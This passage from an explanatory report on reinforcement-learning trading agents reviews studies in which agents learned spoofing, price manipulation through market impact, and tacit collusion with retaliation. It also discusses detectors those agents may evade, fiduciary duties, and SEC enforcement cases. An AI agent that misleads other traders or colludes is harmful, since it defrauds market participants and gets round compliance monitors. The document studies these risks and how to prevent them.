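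These remedies work best together. A bank could reasonably trade with a frozen version, retrain a candidate in the background, compare the two on the fixed situations every week, and replace the frozen version each quarter if validators approve. If the market changes abruptly between replacements, the bank can immediately reduce the agent's limits without retraining it.

### Can watching replace explaining?

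FMSB has good reason to advise putting monitoring before explanation. Methods for explaining a neural network's decisions are approximations, and two of them can produce different explanations of the same trade, whereas orders, positions and losses can be observed directly. Monitoring would also have caught the growing agent easily if someone had compared its positions with the approved version's. SR 26-2 also doesn't require an explanation of each decision.

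But the advice does not distinguish between two kinds of output. A change in behaviour, such as larger positions or more cancelled orders, shows up within days. If a policy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 stops working altogether, however, the bank needs about six years of results to detect the loss of skill reliably. In practice, the bank will stop the agent because of a large loss, or because someone has an independent reason to think the market has changed.

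Monitoring also covers only situations that have occurred. Suppose that in training, one data field was zero only on half-days, when the market closed early, and the agent learned to sell quickly whenever the field was zero. It behaves as intended for months, until the data feed fails at ten in the morning, the field shows zero and the agent quickly sells everything. A validator could have found this problem beforehand by changing one input at a time and recording how the action changed. This tests the policy's outputs, but in a way designed to reveal how it makes decisions.

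Zernikov's hedging agents show what such understanding adds. Their good average results gave no particular reason to ask what would happen if the index fell and volatility barely moved, but a reviewer who knew that the agents hedged less than Black-Scholes prescribes could have asked this before 2022.

Monitoring can therefore replace an explanation of why the agent sold 2,000 shares at 11:04, which few people need, but not knowledge of what the policy relies on and when that is likely to fail. Language-model agents' written reasons seem to provide this knowledge with little effort, but Xia and colleagues caution that making explanations reflect what the agent did requires structured logs of its decisions and observations. A validator can test a stated reason in the same way as a data field. If the agent's stated reason for selling is a profit warning, the validator removes the warning from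 the agent's inputs and checks whether it still sells.

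## Do trading agents learn manipulation or collusion by themselves?

Even a policy that validators understand well can profit from forbidden behaviour, because RL rewards profit. A market-making agent could keep every order below 5,000 shares and finish each day with no inventory, yet earn part of its profit by misleading other traders. Loss limits and expected shortfall (ES) offer little protection against this because they address the firm's own losses, not the losses that successful manipulation causes other people.

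Spoofing means posting orders while intending to cancel them, so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't there. Price manipulation through market impact means buying and selling the same number of shares at a profit that comes only from the trades' own effect on the price. In tacit collusion, competitors hold back from competing without an agreement, typically because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes. Researchers have mostly asked whether training produces these behaviours, which is a separate question from whether the law requires intent.

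### Profiting from one's own market impact

In July 2026, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this in a simulated market for one asset. Each purchase raises the price permanently and each sale lowers it, by this amount:

permanent price change = θ × (order size)^δ

If δ is 1, buying and then selling the same total amount returns the price to where it started, and the round trip makes no money on average. The study used δ = 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far. The effects of buying and selling therefore may not cancel out. Each trade also has a temporary cost that grows with its size.

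The agent has 21 trading steps and must start and finish with no holding. The price has no trend of its own, so any average profit has to come from the agent's own impact on the price.

Tsaknaki and her co-authors compared two ways of learning. In the first, the trader knows the correct formula but not its parameter values, estimates them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and calculates the most profitable round trip. In the second, an RL agent observes only the time, the price and its holding, and learns by trial and error over 500 episodes. The table gives the average profit over 1,000 new simulations, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. In the first and last columns of results, an asterisk marks a profit significantly above zero.

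| Volatility | Formula and numbers known | Numbers estimated from 500 orders | Numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | RL, 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5* |
| 0.0020 | 23* | −1,071 | 13 | 5* |

With equal amounts of data, RL did better than trading on an estimated model at every level of volatility. The estimates were often badly wrong (at the highest volatility, the average estimate of δ from 500 orders was 0.99), and the trader lost heavily by acting on them. With ten times as much data and low volatility, trading on the estimated model earned more than RL. In this simulated market, volatility doesn't change a strategy's expected profit, but it makes that profit harder to measure. At the highest volatility, it would take about 6,000 test runs to distinguish the RL agent's average profit of 11 from chance.

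It is hard to say which row is closest to a real market. The top row's volatility comes from Microsoft's shares in 2018, but it describes price moves over a whole order, while the simulation applies it at each of the 21 steps. Dividing it by √21 gives a per-step volatility of about 0.0037, which is closer to the middle row. But δ = 0.1 is extreme. Almgren and colleagues, whose 2005 estimation method the study borrowed, put δ for permanent impact at about 0.9 for American shares, and the opportunity shrinks as δ approaches 1.

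The agent may also have learned less than it seems. The study rewarded it for buying at each step, not for its cash profit, and it learned to buy until the compulsory sale at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that reward term, the agent sold first instead. An agent would produce the same pattern if it built up whichever position the reward favoured, without learning anything about market impact. Accidental price manipulation is still a problem for a compliance officer, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that RL agents can learn to exploit a market.

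### Learning to spoof

Posting an order and cancelling it are both legal, but combining them in a misleading way is spoofing. Earlier work, such as *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), modelled spoofing directly and studied what encourages a trader to do it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gave an agent only ordinary actions: buying, selling, posting a slightly lower bid, cancelling and waiting. The agent's reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange.

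The agent used Q-learning, a simple kind of RL that estimates how good each action is in each situation. It traded in a simulated market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book. After ten simulated days of training, it earned an average of about $62,000 a day in one configuration, mostly from the fast traders. A detector that Byrd had trained on a hand-written spoofing program gave the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.76, where 1 means certain spoofing. A version that couldn't cancel orders earned $405 a day and scored zero.

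Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, calculated the best strategy for a market maker and asked when it includes spoofing. Any algorithm that learns the best strategy will then learn to spoof. The market maker observes its own inventory and the imbalance in the order book:

imbalance = (shares bid for − shares offered) ÷ (shares bid for + shares offered)

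Both quantities are measured at the best prices. Other traders react strongly to the imbalance. On Nasdaq in April 2023, immediate buy orders for Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the imbalance was above 1/3 as when it was below −1/3. A trader that can create a false imbalance can therefore expect its real orders to trade sooner.

Cartea and his co-authors tested six Nasdaq stocks and found that, for each one, the best strategy includes spoofing over some range of aversion to inventory. The more inventory risk the market maker tolerates, the more often the strategy spoofs. A firm that lowers the inventory penalty in the reward, perhaps because it can afford larger positions, may therefore also lead its agent to spoof more often. Spoofing becomes less attractive as the gap between the buying and selling prices narrows.

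The main result assumes that a large order always tilts the book. For most of the stocks, the result still holds if the order tilts the book only 50% to 80% of the time, but for Cisco and Intel the order has to do so 80% to 96% of the time. García Arenas (2025) found in a later version of this work, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, that manipulation can also arise with a price trend, several price levels or a fixed closing time.

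Learning market makers can spoof more when they share a market. In simulations of Amazon shares with one decision a second and no initial inventory, two separately trained market makers spoofed a combined total of about 40 times in 50 steps when each traded alone. When they traded in the same market, the total rose to about 57, because each also exploited the false imbalances that the other created.

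### Learning to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied agents that learn to compete less. In their simulated market, the informed traders are a few Q-learning agents that cannot communicate. Each observes the traded asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. Noise traders buy and sell at random, while information-insensitive investors buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, without following news. A market maker sees the orders and sets a price, weighing pricing errors against the cost of holding inventory.

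Informed traders who trade heavily move the price against themselves. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) models this market with two traders. Both earn 12.5% more than under competition if both make their orders 25% smaller. But each can earn still more by placing larger orders while the other keeps its orders small. If each trader would earn 100 under competition, the paper's formulas imply that a trader who does this for one period earns 127, while the other's profit falls to 84.

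The agents in Dou and colleagues' market learned to limit their trading through two mechanisms, one of which is a price trigger. When there is little noise, the last price reveals how heavily everyone traded, and the agents learn to trade lightly after a moderate price move and heavily after a large one. An agent that trades heavily today therefore sets off heavy trading tomorrow, which reduces its later profits.

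The agents learn this by trial and error, without planning it. Early in training, heavy trading looks best because it earns high profits against opponents that act at random. Once all the agents trade heavily, it earns less, and they find through occasional experiments that light trading does better after a moderate price move. Light trading then produces another moderate move, so the agents keep trading lightly.

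The other mechanism, over-pruning, is a learning error. Suppose an agent updates its estimate for an action by adding 90% of the old estimate to 10% of the latest result. Light trading always earns $10, while heavy trading earns either $52 or −$28, for an average of $12. One bad result lowers the estimate for heavy trading from $12 to $8, below the $10 for light trading, so an agent that has stopped exploring never tries heavy trading again. One good result raises the estimate to $16, but this effect is temporary because the agent keeps trading heavily and will eventually have a run of bad results.

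| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of less noise | Stronger collusion | Weaker collusion |
| Effect of more weight on future profits | Stronger collusion | Little change |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

In *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, Colliard reports a similar learning error in research with Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo. Their pricing algorithms stopped exploring too soon and settled on uncompetitive prices.

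### Is this really collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and his co-authors themselves say there was none. This seems right for over-pruning, because an agent that trades lightly by mistake isn't cooperating with anyone. The objection is weaker for price triggers, since economists usually define collusion by the threat of punishment that sustains it.

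Tran and Yu devised a test for that threat. They run two copies of a market with the same random numbers, force one agent to compete harder for a single period in one copy, and compare the rival's behavior across the two copies. When they tested Q-learning traders that had moved 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, the rivals did not react, and the deviating agent earned an extra 23% of a period's competitive profit. This supports over-pruning as the explanation. With a tenth of the noise, rivals did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

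This only partly challenges the price trigger. The theory of Dou and his co-authors implies that a price trigger can't work without enough information-insensitive investors, and Tran and Yu's basic market has none. The test can detect punishment, as it did in a different game where two sellers set prices. There, Q-learning agents answered a price cut with a larger one, which made the first cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu also tested language-model agents as traders, and none punished a deviation unless prompted to.

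The strongest evidence of punishment among trading agents comes from Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. They trained ten pairs of agents, each of which had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Both agents in every pair had lower costs than they would have had under competition. Koulouris and Campajola then forced one agent to deviate profitably at the first step. The other agent responded by selling faster, which pushed down the price while the deviator still had units to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating.

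These agents were neural networks that could observe past prices, so the result doesn't depend on Q-learning. But the simulation had almost no random price movement. Agents learn of a deviation only through the price, so ordinary market noise might well hide it. Their response to a deviation was also tiny, roughly a tenth of a unit or less at each step, compared with average sales of ten. A broker would see only the low selling costs it wanted from its agent.

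### Would it happen in a real market?

The algorithms' simplicity is no longer a good reason to dismiss these results, although better algorithms may remove the collusion that comes from learning errors. In earlier research that Tran and Yu cite, deep RL agents that set prices ended up closer to competition. Trading firms upgrade all the time to get ahead of one another, so it is hard to believe Dou and colleagues' argument that traders would avoid upgrading because their rivals would follow and everyone's profits would fall.

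The small number of agents is a better objection to the collusion findings. The same theory predicts that collusion weakens as the number of informed traders grows, and heavily traded shares have many. A corporate bond may have only a few dealers, so FMSB's example of two RL agents making markets in bonds is a more plausible setting. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) also found signs of tacit collusion in simulated electricity markets, particularly when the network was congested, but it calls its results an alarm bell, not conclusive evidence. Spoofing and impact manipulation need only one agent, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

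How long an agent must train matters less than who else is in the simulator. Koulouris and Campajola's pairs of agents trained for 40,000 episodes, which would take 160 years at one per trading day, but a simulator can run them quickly. Byrd's agent needed only ten simulated days. An agent can learn to spoof against simulated traders and then try it on real ones. But to learn collusion before trading live, it has to train against copies of itself or imitations of its rivals, and the real rivals may behave differently.

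The biggest weakness of the evidence on spoofing is that the victims never learn. Byrd's fast traders kept relying on the order book however much they lost. The market makers in Cartea and colleagues' Amazon simulations spoofed in up to about two-thirds of all steps, and other traders reacted the same way every time. Real traders would presumably become suspicious. Spoofing does work in real markets, however. Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. It is still unclear whether an agent would discover spoofing in noisy data.

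As of December 2026, no supervisor appears to have publicly attributed manipulation or collusion in a live securities market to a trading policy that learned it by itself. The closest thing to a reported case is a remark by former SEC chair Gary Gensler that machines in high-frequency trading already show cooperative behaviour without human input. Dou and colleagues mention the remark but give no example.

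The lack of cases is only modest evidence that learned misconduct is rare. The AFM found no RL in use at the Dutch firms it questioned in 2022, so few RL agents may have been trading. Public market data also doesn't show who placed each order. Even a supervisor with full records would struggle to tell whether two agents trade lightly because they learned to limit risk, because they learned badly, or because they learned that trading more aggressively triggers retaliation.

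### What helps to prevent it

Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent acts in a way that looks like manipulation. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who spoofs less as the expected fine rises. The penalty must be large enough to make up for the cases the detector misses. If manipulation earns an extra $500 each time and the detector flags one case in ten, the penalty must exceed $5,000 per detection.

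Byrd tried reducing the agent's reward for a profitable trade in proportion to a spoofing detector's score. He also tried directly lowering the probability of any action that would complete a suspicious sequence.

| Version of the agent | Average detector score | Average daily profit | Fast traders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.76 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.07 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
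| Adjusted choices | 0.04 | $21,871 | $83,964 |
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.00 | $405 | $1,776 |

Byrd concludes that both methods let the agent stay profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason to doubt this. With either safeguard, the fast traders still lost nearly 50 times as much as they did to the agent that couldn't cancel orders. These are the traders that spoofing harms, so the agent may have found ways to mislead them that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the methods can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together.

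Removing the ability to cancel orders eliminated spoofing in this test, but a market maker needs to cancel orders to do its job. The restriction is more practical for an execution agent that only sells immediately, and such an agent can't make a round trip either. It might still collude, since the agents that punished their rivals in Koulouris and Campajola's experiment did so only by selling.

Preventing collusion calls for changes in how agents learn. Tran and Yu report that over-pruning disappears if the algorithm also updates its estimates for actions it did not take. Koulouris and Campajola describe CURB, a method by Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) for discouraging agents from punishing deviations. It penalises an agent for changing its behaviour in response to past events and adds artificial examples of deviations that go unpunished. CURB reduced collusion and retaliation in simulated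 pricing and quantity games. However, a trading agent may have good reasons to respond to past prices, so the same penalty could make it worse at trading.

The remaining safeguard is to test the agent's conduct before release. RTS 6 already requires firms to check that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, but the FCA found that some firms mainly tested whether their algorithms worked. A useful test would put the agent in a simulator whose traders react to the order book, score its behaviour with a detector the agent did not train against, and record which traders lose money to the agent. If the agent's profits come almost entirely from traders who rely on the order book, the firm should find out why. The firm can also check whether the conditions that make spoofing profitable in the model by Cartea et al. hold for the shares it plans to trade and the inventory penalty it plans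 to use.

The forced-deviation test could reveal learned punishment, but only for the deviations the tester tries. In the pricing game, some of Tran and Yu's trained language models made a 20% price cut unprofitable, but cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A firm also can't copy its competitors' agents, but it can test its own agent against copies of itself. This would be realistic if several firms bought the same agent from one supplier. For other cases, Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the market or comparing deviations across similar markets, though the results would be less precise.

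## Can a fiduciary rely on a learned policy?

An agent can stay within its limits, pass validation and trade honestly, and still be wrong for the person whose money it manages. The main fiduciary rules in the US, the EU and Britain cover how the adviser reached a decision, what the adviser told the client, and whether the result fits the client's mandate. They don't forbid learned policies or set a single figure for how much risk a client may bear.

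### What the duties require

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes investment advisers fiduciaries but does not define the duty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides it into care and loyalty. Care means giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking good execution of trades and monitoring the account as often as the relationship requires. The adviser must first understand the client's objectives. For a retail client, this means asking about finances, experience and goals, and for an institution it usually means reading the mandate.

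Loyalty means not putting the adviser's interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Even with that consent, the adviser must still act in the client's best interest.

These duties apply equally to automated advisers, often called robo-advisers. An adviser and a client can narrow the service by contract, but the client cannot waive the duty itself, so a clause accepting "all decisions of the algorithm" would give the adviser little protection. The SEC also notes that negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's main antifraud provisions, so not knowing what a policy does is a poor defence.

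The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) separately requires people who run pension plans for private employers in the US to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of someone familiar with such matters. Courts mainly examine how a trustee investigated an investment rather than how it performed. The Supreme Court held in *Tibble v. Edison* (2015) that trustees must also keep monitoring investments after choosing them.

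In the EU, MiFID II requires investment firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their clients' best interests. Before a firm manages a client's portfolio, it must assess the client's objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. Under a 2017 Commission regulation, automating this assessment does not reduce the firm's responsibility for it. The regulation also requires portfolio managers to tell retail clients when a portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%, but it does not require the managers to sell at those thresholds.

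Britain has similar rules on suitability, and since 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the FCA's Principle 8, a firm must also manage conflicts of interest fairly, both between itself and its customers and between one client and another.

An adviser can turn these duties into questions about a policy:

| Duty | Question | Useful evidence |
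|---|---|---|
| Care in matching | Does the reward fit the client's aims, horizon and tolerance for loss? | Losses in stressed tests, set against what the client can bear |
| Care in investigating | Can the adviser explain the policy's limits? | An independent validation report |
| Care in monitoring | Does anyone check the policy and the client's circumstances often enough? | Dated reviews and a record of what followed |
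| Loyalty | Do any of the policy's choices earn the adviser more? | Fees and commissions that result from its trades |

The chapter summarised by CFA Institute recommends publishing a "policy card" that states a policy's objective, its constraints, the source of its data and what it had to achieve before release. The card would answer much of the second question, but it can't answer the first because it describes the policy, not the client.

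### A good Sharpe ratio for the wrong client

Suppose an adviser has a policy trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio, and a retired 68-year-old client who has $500,000 and withdraws $25,000 a year. The client cannot bear a 30% drawdown. The policy returns an average of 8% a year with a standard deviation of 16%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.5 if cash earns nothing.

Halving every position halves both the average return and the standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.5. The training score is therefore the same for a cautious account and a dangerous one, and the adviser has to choose how large the positions should be.

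| Share of the account the policy trades | Average return | Standard deviation | Chance of a 30% drawdown within 20 years | How long the money lasts at a steady average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 16% | 84% | Indefinitely |
| Half | 4% | 8% | 11% | 41 years |
| A quarter | 2% | 4% | Under 1% | 26 years |

The drawdown figures assume independent, normally distributed daily returns and ignore the withdrawals. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies, so the chances in the lower rows are probably too low.

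The last column assumes that returns never vary, which is the only reason full size looks best there. Suppose the account falls by 30% in the first year and the frightened client moves the remaining $350,000 into an investment that earns a steady 4%. The money then lasts about 21 years, half as long as if the client had earned 4% on the full $500,000 from the start.

If the client cannot bear a 30% fall, even an 11% chance of one may be too high. But a quarter-size account could run out when the client is 94. The right choice depends on the client's health, other income and willingness to spend less, and the reward includes none of these.

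A policy trained to maximize the Sharpe ratio can be suitable for such a client, because the SEC judges advice in the context of the whole portfolio that the adviser manages for the client. If the policy trades a fifth of the portfolio and the rest is in bonds that hold their value, the client loses 6% of the portfolio when the policy's part falls 30%.

The adviser could instead retrain the policy with a penalty on drawdown, but a firm with a thousand clients can't easily train and validate a thousand policies. The firm could make risk tolerance an input to the network, so that a single network learns to take less risk for some clients and more for others. It would then have to test the network at every setting it planned to use.

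The SEC lists retirement, a change in marital status and new tax law as events that could oblige an adviser to inquire about a client again. A policy that observes only market prices will keep trading as before when a client retires, so someone at the firm has to notice and change the setting.

CFA Institute's practitioners' chapter lists clients among the people whose objectives firms could infer through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's behaviour to the objectives that would explain it. This could be a useful check on a questionnaire, but it would be a risky replacement for one. A client who never sold during ten years of rising prices would look very tolerant of risk, although nothing had yet tested that tolerance.

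### When the policy's choices pay the adviser

An adviser can create a conflict of interest simply by choosing a convenient reward for an RL agent. Suppose a hedge fund manager keeps 20% of each year's gains, bears no share of the losses, and trains a policy to maximise its own fee income. If annual returns are normally distributed with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the average fee is 1.40% of the fund. At a standard deviation of 20%, it is 2.15%. Doubling the investors' risk leaves their average return before fees unchanged but raises the manager's average fee by about half, so training will push the policy towards more risk even if nobody intends it.

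Frequent trading raises a similar problem if the adviser owns the broker. With an agent that trades as often as Duong and Huynh's, a 0.1% commission would transfer about 5% of the client's account to the adviser's group over three years. The SEC allows advisers to use affiliated brokers, but only with full disclosure and informed consent.

Such conflicts also occur in ordinary automated advice. In 2022, three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that kept part of each client's money in cash. An affiliated bank profited from lending out the cash, and the firm had not told clients that holding it was likely to lower their returns.

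Three other SEC cases show in more detail what a fiduciary must do when a model makes investment decisions. None involved RL, and the firms settled all three without admitting or denying the findings.

### BlueCrest: an algorithm the clients did not know about

BlueCrest, a British hedge fund manager, ran a flagship fund for outside investors. In October 2011, it launched a second fund with similar strategies for its own partners and employees, and began moving traders into it. The FCA counted 28 portfolio managers who moved over four years. BlueCrest replaced much of their trading in the clients' fund with a semi-automated system called Rates Management Trading (RMT), which was meant to copy what many of the same traders were doing.

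RMT gave each trader a weight, typically between zero and two, that set how much of the trader's activity it was meant to copy. It traded at least a day after the traders did and often left out options, inflation trades and anything bought and sold within the day. The law firm Seward & Kissel, summarising the SEC's order, reports that BlueCrest expected RMT to capture 70–80% of the traders' profit. The delay was sometimes three days, and each day of delay cost 8% of the profit. Debevoise (2021), another law firm, puts the longest delay at four days.

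In June 2013, yields on US government bonds jumped after the Federal Reserve said it would slow its bond purchases. The clients' fund lost about $305.5 million that month, including about $137 million from RMT. In July, the employees' fund cut its allocation to RMT by almost $3 billion, and from August it stopped using RMT. The clients' fund kept using it, and by October RMT had almost 30% of that fund's capital.

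The executives who made these decisions had a financial reason to favour the employees' fund. SEC (2020) reports that they owned 93% of it, a stake worth $1.79 billion at its peak, compared with about $619 million in the clients' fund. BlueCrest also kept a larger share of the performance fees earned by RMT than of those earned by human traders. Its main safeguard was to have senior people with a duty to investors assign traders to funds. The FCA found that this made the conflict worse, because the same people had money in the employees' fund.

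Investors could not judge any of this because BlueCrest had not told them. In September 2013, BlueCrest drafted answers for staff to give investors who asked how the fund allocated money to traders. The answers described RMT as "complementary" to the traders and not the "dominant contributor", although RMT had received the fund's largest allocation in all but three months since its launch. Staff were to avoid discussing how RMT worked because the process was "proprietary". The fund's documents said that BlueCrest "may" manage other funds, but according to Seward & Kissel, the SEC considered such general statements inadequate.

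BlueCrest paid $170 million in the US case. The SEC's *Proposed Plan of Distribution* bases US investors' compensation on the management fees they paid, not on RMT's trading losses. In Britain, the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021) set a fine of £40.8 million, but the case went to a tribunal and ended in October 2025 with a public censure and $101 million in redress for non-US investors.

Seward & Kissel note that RMT made money for the clients' fund overall, and that a manager may run the same strategies for itself and its clients if it makes proper disclosures. BlueCrest's failure was mainly one of loyalty. An adviser that replaces a human manager with a learned policy should tell clients about the change, how much of their money the policy controls and where the policy performs worse than the person it replaced. A firm can keep a network's weights secret, but it must disclose the network's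 known limitations. If the firm withdraws its own money from the policy, clients would want to know that too.

### AXA Rosenberg: a risk control that stopped working

The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) concerns a manager of institutional money whose model chose shares largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated which shares were good value and another estimated their risks. A third part, the optimiser, weighed value against risk and recommended a portfolio.

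In April 2007, the firm installed a new version of the risk part. Some of its components reported risk in percentages and others in decimals, so the optimiser had to convert the decimals. The two programmers who wrote the code linking the parts mistakenly left out this conversion. A 5% risk sent as 0.05 would then look like 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size, so the optimiser gave far too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as those affecting a whole industry. Nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations did not reveal the mistake.

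An employee found the error in June 2009, while comparing a newer version of the model's risk component with the one in use, and argued for fixing it immediately. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Barr Rosenberg, the firm's chairman and co-founder, overruled him and told staff to keep quiet and leave the repair until the new version was ready. Clients were already complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, which the firm blamed on market volatility. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model.

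The firm finished repairing the model in November 2009, the month its chief executive learned of the error. It told clients in April 2010, more than nine months after the discovery. The error had affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. The firm repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty. Its own policy had required staff to report breakdowns in risk controls that cost $25,000 or more. Rosenberg personally paid $2.5 million and had to leave the industry.

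The SEC found that the firm breached its fiduciary duty by concealing the coding error and delaying the repair, not by the error alone. Separately, it found that the company that built the model had broken the rule on compliance programmes, because its procedures did not properly cover the risks of developing, testing and changing the code. An adviser can therefore violate the Act through weak testing even if it hides nothing.

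The same mix-up between decimals and percentages could remove the risk penalty from an RL agent's reward, and it would be harder to repair. AXA Rosenberg could correct its optimiser by changing the code, but correcting the reward code doesn't fix a policy already trained with the faulty reward, because the mistake has affected the network's weights. A firm using that policy would have to retrain and revalidate it, which could take weeks, and would need a safer way to manage clients' money in the meantime. It should also estimate the harm to clients straight away. The SEC criticised the company that built AXA Rosenberg's model for making only rudimentary estimates.

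### Two Sigma: a known weakness left for four years

The New York hedge fund manager Two Sigma took years to deal with its model's weaknesses, though it did not conceal them as AXA Rosenberg had. In January 2025, the SEC announced that two of the firm's companies would pay $90 million in civil penalties for breaching their fiduciary duties, for related compliance and supervision failures, and for violating a separate whistleblower protection rule (SEC, 2025).

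Two Sigma employees knew by March 2019 that some of the firm's investment models had vulnerabilities that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Some funds and accounts did better as a result and others did worse. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to those that had lost. Because it owed a duty to each client, it could not offset one client's losses with another's gains.

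InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* quotes Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting head of enforcement: "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." Two Sigma replied that it reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients.

This case matters for learned policies because good validation produces a list of weaknesses. Suppose a validator reports that a hedging policy does badly when shares fall but volatility barely rises. The report protects clients only if someone must, by a set date, change the policy, limit its use or record why the risk is acceptable. Avoiding the tests wouldn't protect the firm, since negligence is enough for a violation.

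The firm also needs to control who can change the policy. If risk tolerance is one of the network's inputs, a single edit to that number can alter every client's portfolio without changing the weights. A check that compares only the weights with the approved version would miss that edit.

### Guidance on automated advice

The SEC has no separate fiduciary rule for AI, but its staff's 2017 guidance for robo-advisers applies readily to a learned policy. The staff suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages their account, what its assumptions are, and when people might override it. The staff also advised firms to ask clients enough questions to support suitable advice, to test the code before use, and to monitor it afterwards.

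In July 2023, the SEC proposed a much stricter rule on "predictive data analytics". If a broker-dealer or adviser used technology that put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosure would not have been enough. The technologies covered included algorithms that optimise investment outcomes, so the rule would have applied to a portfolio policy whose reward included the firm's revenue. Industry groups objected that it would also cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future rule would need a new proposal.

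The withdrawal left the duties of care and loyalty unchanged. In November 2025, SEC staff included automated investment tools, AI and trading algorithms in their published examination priorities. Examiners planned to check whether firms describe these tools accurately and whether the advice fits clients' profiles. A firm can break the law just by overstating its use of AI. In 2024, two advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using it.

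European supervisors have taken a similar approach. In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA reminded firms that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In September 2025, the FCA said it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing rules, including the Consumer Duty.

### Can it be prudent to rely on an opaque policy?

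Some people would say that a fiduciary can never prudently rely on a neural network that nobody can fully explain. An adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest, and a good track record alone is weak grounds for that belief, because it may take years of results to distinguish even a skilful policy from a lucky one. The adviser must also disclose material risks, which it can't do for weaknesses that nobody has found.

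The usual reply is that human judgement is opaque too. A portfolio manager who sells a share on a hunch may invent the explanation afterwards, and trustees have long hired portfolio managers after looking at their experience, methods and results. Prudence requires diligence from the person relying on a judgement, not a complete account of how it was reached. In some ways a frozen policy is easier to investigate than a person. A trustee can have it run on 2008 prices, or have one input changed to see how its trades differ. A human manager can't be tested on 2008 in the same way, because they remember how the year ended.

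The reply is a persuasive objection to the word "never", but its comparison with people is not entirely fair. A trustee can ask a human manager what would change their mind, and the manager can notice that a situation makes no sense and stop. The manager also owes duties and can lose a career for breaking them. A flaw in a shared model can affect hundreds of portfolios at once, as AXA Rosenberg's did, while one person's bad hunch usually affects only the accounts that person runs.

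The legal standards seem to allow a fiduciary to use an opaque policy after investigating it properly, though no American court appears to have ruled on this for a neural network. Like a validator, the adviser doesn't need an explanation of each trade, but does need to know roughly how much the policy could lose, and in what kind of market, to match it to a client's tolerance for loss. A Sharpe ratio of 0.5 alone isn't enough information to do this for the retired client.

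Zernikov found that short formulas kept much of his hedging networks' advantage over Black-Scholes. If a trustee can get most of the benefit from a rule that anyone can read, the network is harder to justify unless its extra return is large enough to make up for what the trustee can't check.

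## Who answers for a learned trading decision?

A trading policy may still break a rule even if an adviser or trading firm chose it carefully. The policy can't pay a fine, compensate anyone or go to prison, so courts and regulators have to look to the people and companies around it. A hypothetical case shows how exposed each of them is to liability.

A trading firm licenses a market-making policy from a software vendor, retrains it with its own reward and sends its orders through a broker. In one stock, other traders are bidding for 2,000 shares and offering 2,000 at the best prices. The agent offers 500 shares it wants to sell, then posts a bid for 5,000. The bid moves the order-book imbalance from zero to 0.56, not counting the agent's own small offer. Buyers react, the 500 shares sell for a cent more each than they otherwise would, for a gain of $5, and the agent cancels the bid.

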